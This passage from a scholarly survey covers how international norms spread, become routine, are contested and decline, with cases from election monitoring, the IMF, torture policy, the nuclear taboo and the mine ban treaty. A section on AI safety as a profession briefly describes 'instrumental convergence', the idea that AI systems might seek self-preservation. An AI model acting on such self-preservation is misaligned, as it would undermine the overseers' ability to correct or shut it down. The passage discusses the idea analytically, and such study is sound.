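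Hyde counted a government's commitment as uncertain if the country was holding its first multiparty election, an earlier election had been suspended, or a transitional government was in charge. Uncertainty had a large effect, which supports her theory, since these governments had the most to gain from a credible signal. Aid had a small effect, though Hyde regards it as only a rough proxy for the rewards on offer. The share of other elections in the region that had observers made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that governments were simply copying their neighbours.

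Hyde's account of election observation challenges Finnemore and Sikkink's model. The practice spread slowly and then quickly, as the model predicts, but Hyde finds no campaign behind its early growth. Before 1990, the United Nations refused many invitations to observe elections because it thought observing them would violate sovereignty. Hyde therefore warns against assuming that norm entrepreneurs are behind every new norm. Judith Kelley, another political scientist, gives them a larger role, but Hyde replies that nearly all the evidence of their work comes from after the Cold War, when the practice was already widespread.

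Her regressions start in 1991, so they can't show how the practice began. Coercion probably also played a larger part later. After a coup, Western donors often demanded an internationally certified election before restoring normal relations. Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, rejected observers in 2000, saying his country could run its own elections. He admitted them in 2005, when the United States and members of the European Union were paying for nearly a third of Ethiopia's budget. Opposition parties had demanded observers too, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered.

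### From repression to compliance

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink tried to explain how an insincere promise can lead to real change. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), they and their colleagues studied eleven countries, including Chile, Kenya and Indonesia, and set out a "spiral model" with five phases:

1. **Repression.** The government abuses its opponents, and campaigners abroad have too little information to respond.
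2. **Denial.** Campaigners publicize the abuses, and the government rejects both the charges and outsiders' right to make them.
3. **Tactical concessions.** The government releases some prisoners or makes other small changes to reduce the pressure.
4. **Prescriptive status.** The government accepts the norm as valid, ratifies treaties and changes its laws.
5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** Officials follow the norm as a matter of course.

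The third phase is crucial. A government may make concessions only to get its aid restored, but those concessions give its opponents at home more room to organize. Once its officials start answering criticism in the language of human rights, they find it harder to dismiss the next complaint. Pressure then comes from inside and outside the country at once.

Chile under Augusto Pinochet went through something like this, though not in a neat order. Pinochet replaced his most notorious secret police force in 1977, a typical concession. A few months later he held a vote asking Chileans to support him against criticism from the United Nations, which was closer to denial. His government ratified the convention against torture in September 1988, and the following month observers attended the referendum on his rule, which he lost. No one could have told from the ratification alone whether Chile had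 accepted the norm or was making another concession.

Checkel objected that the model does not explain why officials become open to argument only after pressure has weakened their resistance. In his Ukrainian case, persuasion came first and there was very little public pressure.

Risse, Ropp and Sikkink revised the model in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013). They conceded that they had said too little about the last step, from committing to a norm to complying with it, and no longer expected commitment to lead readily to compliance. They now stressed that the likelihood of compliance depends on whether the country is a democracy, whether the state controls its territory, and whether the central government can carry out the rule itself or must rely on many other people. It also depends on how vulnerable the government is to material pressure and how much it cares about its reputation.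 The United States was a hard case because it had ratified the convention against torture and then tortured detainees after the attacks of September 2001, and other countries had little power to make it stop.

They also added capacity-building, such as training police and judges, to coercion, incentives and persuasion as ways to get states to comply. Shaming by other governments won't end torture in a country whose government can't control its own police.

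### Signatures and conduct

A rapid rise in the number of adopters is poor evidence that states are changing their behavior. Treaties with no enforcement are easy to join, but even a harder commitment becomes less informative as more states make it. At first, inviting election observers helped distinguish governments that meant to hold an honest election. Once pseudo-democrats were also inviting them, outsiders had to read the observers' reports to tell whether an election was honest.

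To detect a cascade in how states behave, researchers need to compare each state's conduct before and after adoption, and with that of similar states that did not adopt. The information should come from a source other than the government being assessed, and the standard for judging conduct must stay the same over time. Fariss's criticism shows how a shift in that standard could make improvement look like decline.

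Compliance is easier to check for some norms than for others. Members of the mine ban treaty must destroy their stockpiles within four years, apart from a small number kept for training, and outsiders can check how many mines remain. A promise to respect minorities is harder to check, but a researcher can still ask whether the government has appointed officials, set aside money and punished violations. Ukraine had adopted laws protecting minorities but would have done badly on this test.

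What a government does once the pressure eases also helps show why it complied. If it drops the norm as soon as aid ends or a particular minister leaves, it was probably acting out of self-interest, or only a few people in it were ever committed. If it keeps to the norm when a violation would be hard to detect and have few consequences, that is much stronger evidence that it has come to accept the norm.

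Hyde found that election observers can directly reduce fraud, but that some governments switched to manipulation that observers were less likely to catch or condemn. A researcher who counted only stuffed ballot boxes might mistakenly conclude that honest elections were spreading.

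## How professions and bureaucracies make a norm routine

A government may follow a norm even when nobody is watching because the officials who carry it out no longer treat it as a choice. Once they have internalized the norm, anyone who wants to depart from it has to explain why to colleagues who may find the idea strange.

A norm can take hold in people's beliefs or in an organization's procedures. An army doctor who treats a wounded enemy may believe that every patient deserves care, while a clerk who sends a form to the legal department may have no opinion about the rule behind it. People who change jobs take their beliefs with them, but the organization's procedures stay in place unless a superior rewrites them.

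Finnemore and Sikkink emphasize professional training, which passes on values as well as technical knowledge. In their examples, doctors learn to value life above all else, and soldiers learn to sacrifice it for strategic goals. Finnemore and Sikkink expected policy to increasingly reflect professional values as governments and international organizations hired more professionals.

They also point to habit, drawing on an older theory of European integration. It held that officials who worked together on technical tasks would come to trust one another, and that this trust would in time become habitual and change how they saw themselves. A new procedure could therefore change norms without anyone intending it. But habit is hard to study because people acting from habit seldom record their reasons.

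### Ecologists and economists

The political scientist Peter Haas studied a case in which a norm entered government through recruitment. In 1975 the countries around the Mediterranean agreed on a plan to clean up the sea, sponsored by the United Nations Environment Programme. The first rules covered dumping from ships and aircraft and cooperation in oil emergencies. A 1980 protocol extended them to pollution from land, which meant that countries had to regulate their own factories and sewage.

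Haas found that ecologists had persuaded governments to create new agencies for the clean-up and to staff them with people who shared their views. These officials then pressed their own governments for stricter rules, and countries where they had gained influence did more to comply. Haas doubted that powerful states had dictated the plan, because the rules became broader and stricter while France, the strongest candidate, was losing its dominance in the region.

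This makes French orders an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the ecologists caused the change. Governments appointed them, and a government that already wanted clean beaches for its tourists had good reason to hire ecologists. The best evidence for Haas's account would be a government that hired them for some other purpose and then changed its policy. Algeria comes fairly close, since it at first suspected that environmental rules would hold back its industry and later became a supporter.

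At the World Bank, professional training led economists to resist the new basic-needs norms described earlier. The Bank's procedures reinforced this resistance because staff had to justify a loan by estimating its economic return, which is much easier for a power station than for a village clinic.

William Ascher, who interviewed Bank staff for a study published in 1983, traced much of the resistance to how the staff understood their professional role. They resisted even though the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, had been urging them to do more about poverty since the early 1970s. The economists became more receptive when the norm was expressed in economic terms. *Redistribution with Growth* (1974), by the Bank's chief economist, Hollis Chenery, and others, proposed measuring a country's progress with an index that could give extra weight to income gains among the poor. This resembles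 the localization that Acharya described in Southeast Asia, though here the norm was adapted to a profession rather than a region.

### The IMF and capital controls

In the mid-1980s, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) began encouraging countries to remove capital controls, which are restrictions on moving money across borders, such as limits on foreign loans or purchases of shares. *Normative change from within* (Chwieroth, 2008) describes how the staff adopted this norm even though the IMF had never formally endorsed it and its founding treaty allows governments to use capital controls.

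Chwieroth attributes the IMF staff's support for free movement of capital to recruitment, adaptation and learning. The IMF hired economists with new views, and existing staff adjusted their methods to new circumstances or revised their beliefs. The staff began promoting the norm when neither the IMF's management nor its member states were actively encouraging them to. This timing is his main evidence against the common explanation that Wall Street banks and the US Treasury wanted new markets and used the IMF to open them. Supporters of the norm still disagreed about how quickly to apply it. "Gradualists" wanted countries to open up in stages, while others favoured a "big bang".

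The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office supported part of this account in 2005, after reviewing the IMF's advice to a sample of emerging economies between 1990 and 2004. It found that the IMF had no explicit mandate to promote removing capital controls, and that the lack of an official position left staff free to use their own judgement. Their advice therefore varied by country, and they advised only some governments on the order in which to carry out reforms.

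The evaluators also found no evidence that the IMF had used significant leverage to make countries open up faster than they wanted. Governments often had their own reasons, such as joining the European Union. The staff's conversion is therefore better evidence about the IMF than about why its members changed policy. *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets* studies the members, using data on policymakers' professional training. It argues that a government was more likely to remove capital controls when it had a coherent team of economists who favoured free markets. The Mediterranean problem arises here too, because a government that already wants to remove controls may appoint such a team to do so.

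Powerful states may have influenced the IMF even without giving it orders. Many IMF economists had trained at American universities, so ideas popular in the United States could reach the IMF through hiring. Staff also share power with an executive board that represents the member states. *The Politics of World Polity* argues that IMF positions on taxation and capital controls came out of struggles among the staff, within the board, and between the two.

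Those struggles mattered in 1997, when the IMF's leaders sought to amend its founding treaty to give it a mandate over the removal of capital controls. The Asian financial crisis broke out the same year, and the amendment failed. *The IMF and capital account liberalization* therefore classes free movement of capital as a norm that emerged without becoming institutionalized. The case does not fit the usual order of the life cycle, since much of the staff had accepted the norm before member states had written it into the rules.

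The IMF case also shows that professionals can revise a norm they have internalized. By 2005 most of the staff seemed to accept that capital controls could be useful in some conditions. The IMF made this position official in an "institutional view" published in December 2012, after three years of rethinking, according to Inter Press Service's *IMF Shift on Capital Controls Belies "Pro-Liberalisation Bias"* (2012). Critics, including some inside the IMF, thought the change too small. *Controlling capital* (Chwieroth, 2014) explains the caution as a way of building coalitions. Officials added limited acceptance of controls to the older belief that capital should generally move freely, so colleagues could support the change without admitting they had been wrong.

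### Lawyers in the chain of command

Armed forces rely more on legal review, in which a lawyer checks a plan against the rules before anyone carries it out. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that join it to have legal advisers available to commanders and to check whether new weapons would be lawful. The United States has not ratified that treaty, but it built its own system after American soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. By the Gulf War of 1991, American military lawyers were reviewing lists of bombing targets.

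For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), the legal scholar Laura Dickinson interviewed American military lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. She concluded that they were most effective when they lived and worked alongside the troops, were committed to the rules, had a separate legal hierarchy behind them, and could bring about rewards or punishments. A commander who knows and trusts the lawyer may ask for advice before settling on a plan, while it is easier to change.

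Dickinson relied largely on the lawyers' own accounts, and they had reason to think their advice mattered. Critics add that a lawyer's approval can make an attack seem legitimate without making it less destructive.

A better test is what the lawyers do when their superiors want to break the norm. In early 2003 the senior lawyers of the American armed services objected in writing to harsh interrogation methods that the Pentagon was considering. Their objections are good evidence that they had internalized the norm, since they gained nothing by objecting. But a Pentagon working group followed the Justice Department's more permissive reading of the law. Political leaders also choose who leads the military lawyers' separate hierarchy. In February 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and air force and said he did not want military lawyers to be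 roadblocks.

### How bureaucracies distort the norms they carry

In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that international organizations get much of their authority from expertise and impersonal rules, but that both can also lead them to defeat their own purposes. Staff may come to treat a rule as an end in itself, apply one formula to very different countries, or make small exceptions so often that they become normal practice.

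The UN refugee agency shows how exceptions can accumulate. Its rules forbid sending refugees home against their will. During the 1980s, as governments grew tired of hosting refugees, the agency came to see return as the best solution to most crises. Staff gave more weight to their own view of whether conditions at home had improved and less to whether the refugees wanted to go. In 1994 the agency began promoting the mass return of Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh to Burma, and it kept calling the programme voluntary although many of the refugees did not know they could refuse.

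Pressure from governments clearly contributed, and Barnett and Finnemore do not deny it, but they argue that it can't fully explain why staff who had joined the agency to protect refugees believed they were protecting them. The agency's procedures had turned a difficult question about consent into one that officials could answer without asking the refugees.

Barnett and Finnemore give a similar account of the UN's failure to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. UN officials had learned that peacekeepers should be impartial and act with the consent of the parties, a belief recently strengthened by a disastrous mission in Somalia. At first they treated the killings in Rwanda as part of a renewed civil war, in which their rules advised against taking sides. Powerful states did not want to intervene either, so better advice from the officials might have changed nothing. Still, the case shows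 the danger of an almost automatic norm, which officials may follow in situations it was not designed for.

### Whether the public internalizes norms too

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars attribute this partly to a nuclear taboo. If ordinary people had internalized the taboo, they would reject a nuclear strike without weighing its advantages. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this prediction on about 750 Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013).

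Participants read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. The president could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and both options would kill about the same number of civilians. When each had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, slightly more than half did. Many of those who opposed nuclear use gave the practical reason that it might encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. The researchers concluded that the public had a weak aversion to nuclear weapons rather than a taboo.

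In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino made using nuclear weapons much harder to justify morally. They designed a scenario to resemble the American decision to bomb Hiroshima in 1945, and YouGov presented it to a representative sample of American adults. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 sailors, about as many people as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the war stalls. The president can either send troops on to Tehran, with the loss of 20,000 American lives, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

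According to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, 59% backed the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that almost 60% still approved when it would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). These figures measure approval of a strike the president had already chosen, and fewer people preferred it when asked to choose for themselves. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve (Stanford News, 2017). Among supporters of the strike, 84% held Iran's leaders morally responsible, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*.

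In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but attitudes had changed a good deal by 2015. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a survey from that year that repeated a different poll question from 1945. Only 28.5% supported the decision to drop both bombs, and 31.6% would have preferred a demonstration first. The share opposed to any use had tripled, but only to 14.4%. Americans had evidently become more critical of the 1945 decision without ruling out a similar one.

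*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports similar results from experiments with nearly 3,000 American participants. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Support for nuclear use was particularly strong among people with punitive attitudes.

Several scholars have questioned what such experiments can show. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that the scenarios were fictitious and had no real political stakes, so they built their own experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. In a real crisis, people would also hear from generals, allies and opposition politicians. Washington Monthly noted that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no advice in Sagan and Valentino's scenario. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment for *The Stopping Power of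 Norms* (2020) and found that prompting participants to think about the laws of war reduced support for the attack. This suggests that many people hold the norm but are far from internalizing it, since they apply it only when reminded.

Defenders of the taboo also reply that it was never mainly a matter of public opinion. Nina Tannenwald based *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) on the decisions of American leaders. The taboo constrained even some who disliked it. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about it and wanted to destroy it. In 1950, NSC-68, a major American strategy paper, had assumed that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that more people in other countries would doubt it was just. Schwartz (2024) quotes it as an early version of the idea that the reaction would be worse abroad than at home.

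In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly compared the public with officials more directly by studying records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out international crises. The players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the survey participants. The comparison is imperfect because the games and surveys used different scenarios and often took place decades apart. The officials may also have feared Soviet retaliation, while Iran could not threaten comparable retaliation in Sagan and Valentino's story.

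*Nuclear Shibboleths*, published in *International Organization* in 2025, calls the survey evidence impressive but objects to the theory behind it. The non-use of nuclear weapons can have several causes, which may respond differently to changes in technology. An official who avoids nuclear weapons because they kill civilians indiscriminately might accept a small and very accurate one, while someone who thinks a civilized country does not use nuclear weapons of any kind would still reject it.

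The experiments make it hard to argue that the American public has internalized a nuclear taboo, but they provide little evidence about whether officials have. If only officials have, the norm depends on a small group of people. *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering nuclear use during a war. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Officers must refuse a clearly illegal order, and in 2017 General John Hyten, then in charge of the country's nuclear forces, said he would tell the president if an order was illegal. No one has had to test this in practice.

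### Whether AI work is a profession in this sense

These cases suggest that three things help a profession make a norm routine. Shared training gives members the same idea of good work. Licensing lets the profession expel members who violate its standards. The power to refuse lets a member stop or at least delay an action. Licensing isn't always necessary, since the IMF's economists changed their organization's advice without it. It matters most when an employer wants the norm broken, because a doctor or lawyer who complies may lose the right to practise anywhere.

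AI researchers share a good deal of technical training but much less training in safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea, basic to AI safety, that AI systems with very different goals might all seek such things as self-preservation. The least concerned experts also tended to know least about such concepts. The sample was small, but such results would be unlikely in a profession that had internalized a safety norm.

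AI researchers also need no licence, so no professional body can bar one from the field for reckless work. Those who object to a project can mostly refuse only by resigning, and the company can then hire someone else. A California law passed in September 2025 protects certain employees of frontier AI companies if they report catastrophic risks, but it does not let an employee halt a project. Employees can also act together, as some did in a public statement in 2026.

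Government AI safety institutes are closer to the agencies that Haas studied. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) noted that they combine technical expertise with the standing of a government body, and recommended that they help write international safety standards. Such standards could turn a norm into procedure because, although usually voluntary, they become binding if a law refers to them. But the main international standards bodies typically revise their standards only every five years, which is very slow for AI.

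The institutes have had little power to block a model's release. When the US Department of Commerce renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it said the centre would test companies' models under voluntary agreements. Britain, which had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute that February, had not given it legal power to block a release. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which from August 2026 allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market. Experts in the Commission's AI Office can recommend a restriction, but the Commission makes the decision.

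## How norms are resisted, reinterpreted and reversed

The life-cycle model describes a norm's path from its first campaigners to the officials who routinely apply it. It is much less useful for understanding people who oppose a norm from the start or governments that try to undo one later. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that a new norm must compete with other norms and interests, but they said little about who resists or how.

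### The defenders' advantages

Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, uses the term "norm antipreneurs" for people who defend entrenched rules against those who want to change them. Bloomfield thinks antipreneurs start with an advantage because entrepreneurs must show both that the existing rule causes a serious problem and that the new norm would solve it, while antipreneurs need to defeat only one of these claims. They can dismiss warnings about the problem as alarmism or, if that fails, criticize the untested solution. Bloomfield cites the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people seldom drop an old idea until it fails badly, and often keep it even then unless a credible replacement already has support.

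Procedure also helps defenders of existing norms. Governments designed most international bodies to protect their own sovereignty, so change usually requires consensus, a large majority or the absence of a veto. Opponents of the "responsibility to protect" used these rules against it. Under that principle, which UN members endorsed in 2005, each state must protect its people from genocide and similar atrocities, and other states should step in if it fails. In 2007 a UN mission to Darfur in Sudan wrote a critical report that invoked the principle. Sudan rallied Arab and Asian governments to block discussion of the report, and a second group of experts produced one that did not mention the principle. China argued that the Security Council should stop invoking the idea until the General Assembly had reached a broad consensus. The Secretary-General also wanted staff to promote the principle,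 but the UN's budget committee did not approve the money until 2010.

Whoever is defending the current rules has the advantage. The International Whaling Commission, founded in 1946 to manage the whaling industry, can change its catch quotas only by a three-quarters majority. Opponents of whaling reached that majority by recruiting new members. Membership rose from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when the Commission voted to reduce the commercial quota to zero. Lifting the ban requires the same majority. Bloomfield calculates that Japan, with the 89 members split about evenly, would need some 45 more supporters, but that would give it only two-thirds of the votes. Three-quarters would take about 89 more. Japan gave up in 2019, left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

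Not everyone fits neatly on one side. Bloomfield places two further roles between the pure entrepreneur and the pure antipreneur:

- A competitor entrepreneur agrees that the rules should change but wants a different new norm. Brazil took this role in 2011 with its "Responsibility while Protecting" proposal.
- A creative resister gives a little ground to keep the rest. After the financial crisis of 2008, some accounting firms and credit rating agencies promoted religious and environmental investments, while the financial industry went on largely regulating itself.

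Clifford Bob doubts that norm entrepreneurs and defenders of existing norms (antipreneurs) differ much in their tactics. In campaigns over gun control and gay rights, he found both camps building coalitions, looking for friendly forums and smearing each other. Bloomfield replies that neither issue had a firmly established international rule to defend. This seems right, but it means researchers have to show that a rule is entrenched before treating its supporters as antipreneurs.

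### Norms that keep changing

Other critics object to treating a norm as a fixed object that moves through stages. Krook and True (2010), in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, prefer to treat norms as processes, because people keep arguing about what a norm means after governments have adopted it, which they call internal dynamism. A norm may also change because other norms around it are changing, which they call external dynamism.

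The norm of women's suffrage, which Finnemore and Sikkink used as a model of success, later came to require much more than the vote. In 1945 only slightly more than half of the UN's 51 members gave women equal voting rights, and early UN work concentrated on the right to vote and stand for office. By the 1970s women had these rights in most countries but still held few elected posts, so delegates to a 1975 UN conference in Mexico City asked governments to set goals and timetables for getting more women into office. Ten years later, in Nairobi, delegates connected women's participation to peace and human rights. The platform that 189 states agreed in Beijing in 1995 included a target of 30% women.

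Krook and True also argue that vague norms spread well because each government can read its own meaning into them. Problems arise when governments put these norms into practice. The Beijing platform called for "gender mainstreaming", which means considering how every policy affects women and men. In some cases the policy became a pretext for abolishing programmes aimed at women.

The political scientist Antje Wiener made disputes over a norm's validity, meaning or scope, which she calls contestation, their own subject of research. She argues that officials and lawyers from different traditions will read the same words differently, and that debating these differences can make a norm more legitimate. Few governments openly deny that states owe their citizens human rights, for example, but many object to enforcing those rights by military intervention. Wiener wants everyone affected to have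 regular chances to debate the rules that connect the principle to its enforcement. Bloomfield objects that this works only among people who want some new norm, which excludes antipreneurs.

Wayne Sandholtz describes rule change as a series of cycles. A general rule never fits every case, so eventually somebody's action starts a dispute. Governments argue, the rule ends up stronger, weaker or different, and the next dispute starts from the changed rule. His example is the plunder of art in war, which was acceptable for centuries. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, his victims wanted their treasures back, and some wanted to plunder France in return. Britain argued against plundering France and won, using precedents and its considerable power. Later treaties wrote down the new norm. The Nazis broke it on a huge scale, and in 1945 the Western allies defended it when the Soviet Union wanted to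 plunder Germany. Sandholtz thinks the norm came out stronger, although Soviet troops took a great deal of German art, some of which is still in Russia.

Practices can also drift away from norms without any dispute, with no entrepreneur pushing for the change and no antipreneur resisting it. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025), distinguish norms from practices, the patterns of action that people perform without much reflection. For example, most outside observers think UN peacekeeping has changed markedly, including its rules on using force, while people who do the work often describe continuity.

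Supporters of the life-cycle model can answer much of this criticism. To test Finnemore and Sikkink's claim that different actors and motives matter at each stage, a researcher has to treat a norm's content as fixed for a while. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a hundred governments adopted one norm or a hundred different ones. Supporters can also treat the demand for women in office as a second norm, with its own campaigners and rapid spread. Norms do not always need to be vague to spread, either. The mine ban spread quickly even though it was precise about the weapon and the deadline for destroying it.

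This reply requires researchers to say in advance what a norm's core is. Otherwise, they could count any reinterpretation as a new norm and would never find that an old one had changed. The reply also does not explain reversals, since the 1998 model has no stage in which states abandon a norm.

### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

Some disputes seem to help a norm, while others damage it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, attribute the difference to what the parties are arguing about. In an applicatory dispute, they accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there. Such disputes can strengthen a norm by making it more precise. In a justificatory dispute, they disagree about whether the norm should bind anyone at all. If more and more governments doubt that it should, violations spread and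 other governments stop condemning them.

The cyclone that hit Myanmar in 2008 led to a useful dispute over the responsibility to protect. The military government refused foreign help, and the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke the principle. Other governments rejected the idea, which made it clear that the principle does not cover natural disasters unless the government is itself responsible for massive harm to its people. Nobody in the argument denied that states have a duty to protect their populations. In 2009 most members of the General Assembly chose to work on carrying out the principle rather than renegotiate it.

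In the dispute over the commercial whaling ban, the parties at first argued mainly over how the ban applied, but later over whether commercial whaling was wrong at all. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann thought this shift endangered the ban. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission in 2019 partly supports their view. But Japan also stopped hunting whales in the Antarctic when it left, so the loss of support for the ban did not simply lead to more whaling.

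Bloomfield thinks the distinction is too neat. A new norm needs precedents, and opponents can prevent them by objecting to every proposed use while claiming to accept the principle. China's position on Darfur in 2007 looks like this. So does some of what followed NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, which the Security Council authorized to protect civilians and which ended with the fall of the government. More than a dozen states said NATO had abused the principle, and Russia and China then used their vetoes over Syria. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann classed these as disputes about application, but a principle that governments endorse and hardly ever apply is weak.

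In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) compared four present-day norms with two historical cases, privateering (the licensing of private ships to attack an enemy's trade) and the slave trade. They found that norms survive disputes over application as long as the disputes do not become permanent. In the present-day cases, challengers began attacking a norm's validity when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. The condition about permanence largely answers Bloomfield's objection, but it makes the theory harder to use for prediction, since nobody knows during a dispute how long it will last.

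### Torture after 2001

The United States helped draft the 1984 convention against torture. In 1999 it told the UN committee that monitors the convention that "No exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture", but within three years its lawyers were preparing justifications for it.

McKeown's *Norm regress*, which concentrates on the United States, extends the norm life cycle to include decline. Decline begins when officials he calls "norm revisionists" challenge an established norm and bring on a crisis of legitimacy. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, he argues that the challenge does lasting damage even if the norm's defenders win back most of the lost ground, because people have begun to debate something that used to be beyond debate. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) introduced his article by noting that constructivists had paid much less attention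 to how norms die than to how they begin.

Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, studied how other countries reacted. With this work, one of the two life-cycle theorists took up reversal herself. Between 2001 and 2009 the CIA held at least 119 prisoners in a secret detention programme, with the cooperation of some forty foreign governments. Government lawyers defended harsh interrogation with three arguments:

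- The Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan.
- The legal definition of torture was too narrow to cover the methods in use.
- The president had the authority to override laws against torture.

In public, officials continued to insist that the United States did not torture anyone. Schmidt and Sikkink call the American policy "covert validity contestation", because officials attacked the norm's validity while pretending to respect it. They argue that the ban on torture allows no exceptions, so a government that claims one for terrorists is rejecting the core of the norm. Some scholars have instead described the case as a dispute about how the norm applies.

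This poses a problem for the original distinction. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had suggested that an American breach might even strengthen the norm if the United States justified it as a valid exemption, or if other states condemned it. The first possibility makes no sense for a norm that allows no exemptions. The second has more support. No state withdrew from any of the three main treaties against torture. Of the forty or so countries that joined the global convention after 2000, ten rejected the authority of its monitoring committee to investigate them, a higher proportion than before. But other governments also became more willing to object to such opt-outs. Hardly any had protested before 2000, and 26 did so formally afterwards. Qatar withdrew its reservations, perhaps because of these objections.

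Strong democracies, especially those where courts could enforce the ban on torture, tended to confront the United States. Some repressive governments called the Americans hypocrites and went on torturing as before. States that had helped with the CIA programme seem to have committed more abuses afterwards. American influence is only one explanation, because governments willing to host a secret prison may have been becoming more abusive anyway.

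McKeown's case is stronger within the United States. In *How Norms Die* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2014), the philosopher Christopher Kutz reports that public support for torture rose after 2001, and he takes opinion polls as evidence that the norm against torture was probably dead. He argues that earlier officials had sometimes broken the norm in secret but had not regarded torture as an option to weigh against others.

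Official policy recovered better than public opinion. The Justice Department withdrew the legal memos in 2004, though abuse in secret prisons continued until late 2007. Barack Obama banned the CIA's methods in January 2009, and in 2015 Congress limited all agencies to the techniques in the army's interrogation manual. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back methods much worse than waterboarding, but Schmidt and Sikkink noted in 2019 that his administration had not done so. Congress would probably not have needed the 2015 law if officials had still found torture unthinkable, so the restored rule now depended more on law than on habit.

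### Leaving the mine ban

For years the treaty banning anti-personnel mines seemed to influence even the powers that had refused to join it. Bloomfield noted in 2015 that the United States, Russia, China and India had largely come to follow the ban, especially by not selling mines. Russia has since laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to the Ukrainian army.

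On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Two weeks later Finland's government announced that it intended to leave. Under the treaty, a withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the United Nations.

| State | Parliament approved withdrawal | Notice to the UN | Membership ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
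| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The four ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their armies needed more freedom to choose their weapons. They promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that neighbouring Russia was an aggressive state that had never joined the treaty and used mines ruthlessly.

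Ukraine's position is different because the treaty does not allow a state to leave during an armed conflict. Its government told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, and other members objected that the treaty does not permit suspension either.

These governments said that their own security no longer allowed them to keep the mine ban, but they did not call it a mistake for the rest of the world. An exception for dangerous neighbours contradicts the core of the norm, and not only its application, because members promise never to use the weapon "under any circumstances". An exception for terrorists contradicts the ban on torture in much the same way. American officials hid what they were doing, whereas the five governments gave their reasons openly, won large majorities in parliament and followed the treaty's own procedure for leaving. They ended their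 legal obligations without breaking them, which arguably does the norm more harm than a hidden violation, since a government that conceals a violation still expects others to disapprove.

The withdrawals also look a little like a cascade in reverse. When the ministers made their recommendation, Estonia's defence ministry said it had no plans to stockpile or use the mines, but that countries in the region should decide together. That is an argument for following one's neighbours, not one based on military need. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the stigma would make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines again.

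The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty in 2025, bringing its membership to 166. The five departures reduced it to 161 by late February 2026. Most members remained, but those that left were among the countries with the strongest military reasons to want mines. Pacific island states give up very little by joining. By early 2026 Finland, Lithuania and Poland all planned to produce mines.

### Whether norms die

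In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued that norms decline through a cascade of violations. One state breaks the norm, nobody punishes it, and others conclude that they can do the same. The norm has disappeared once people no longer describe the new practice as a violation. Their examples include the norms against using mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning.

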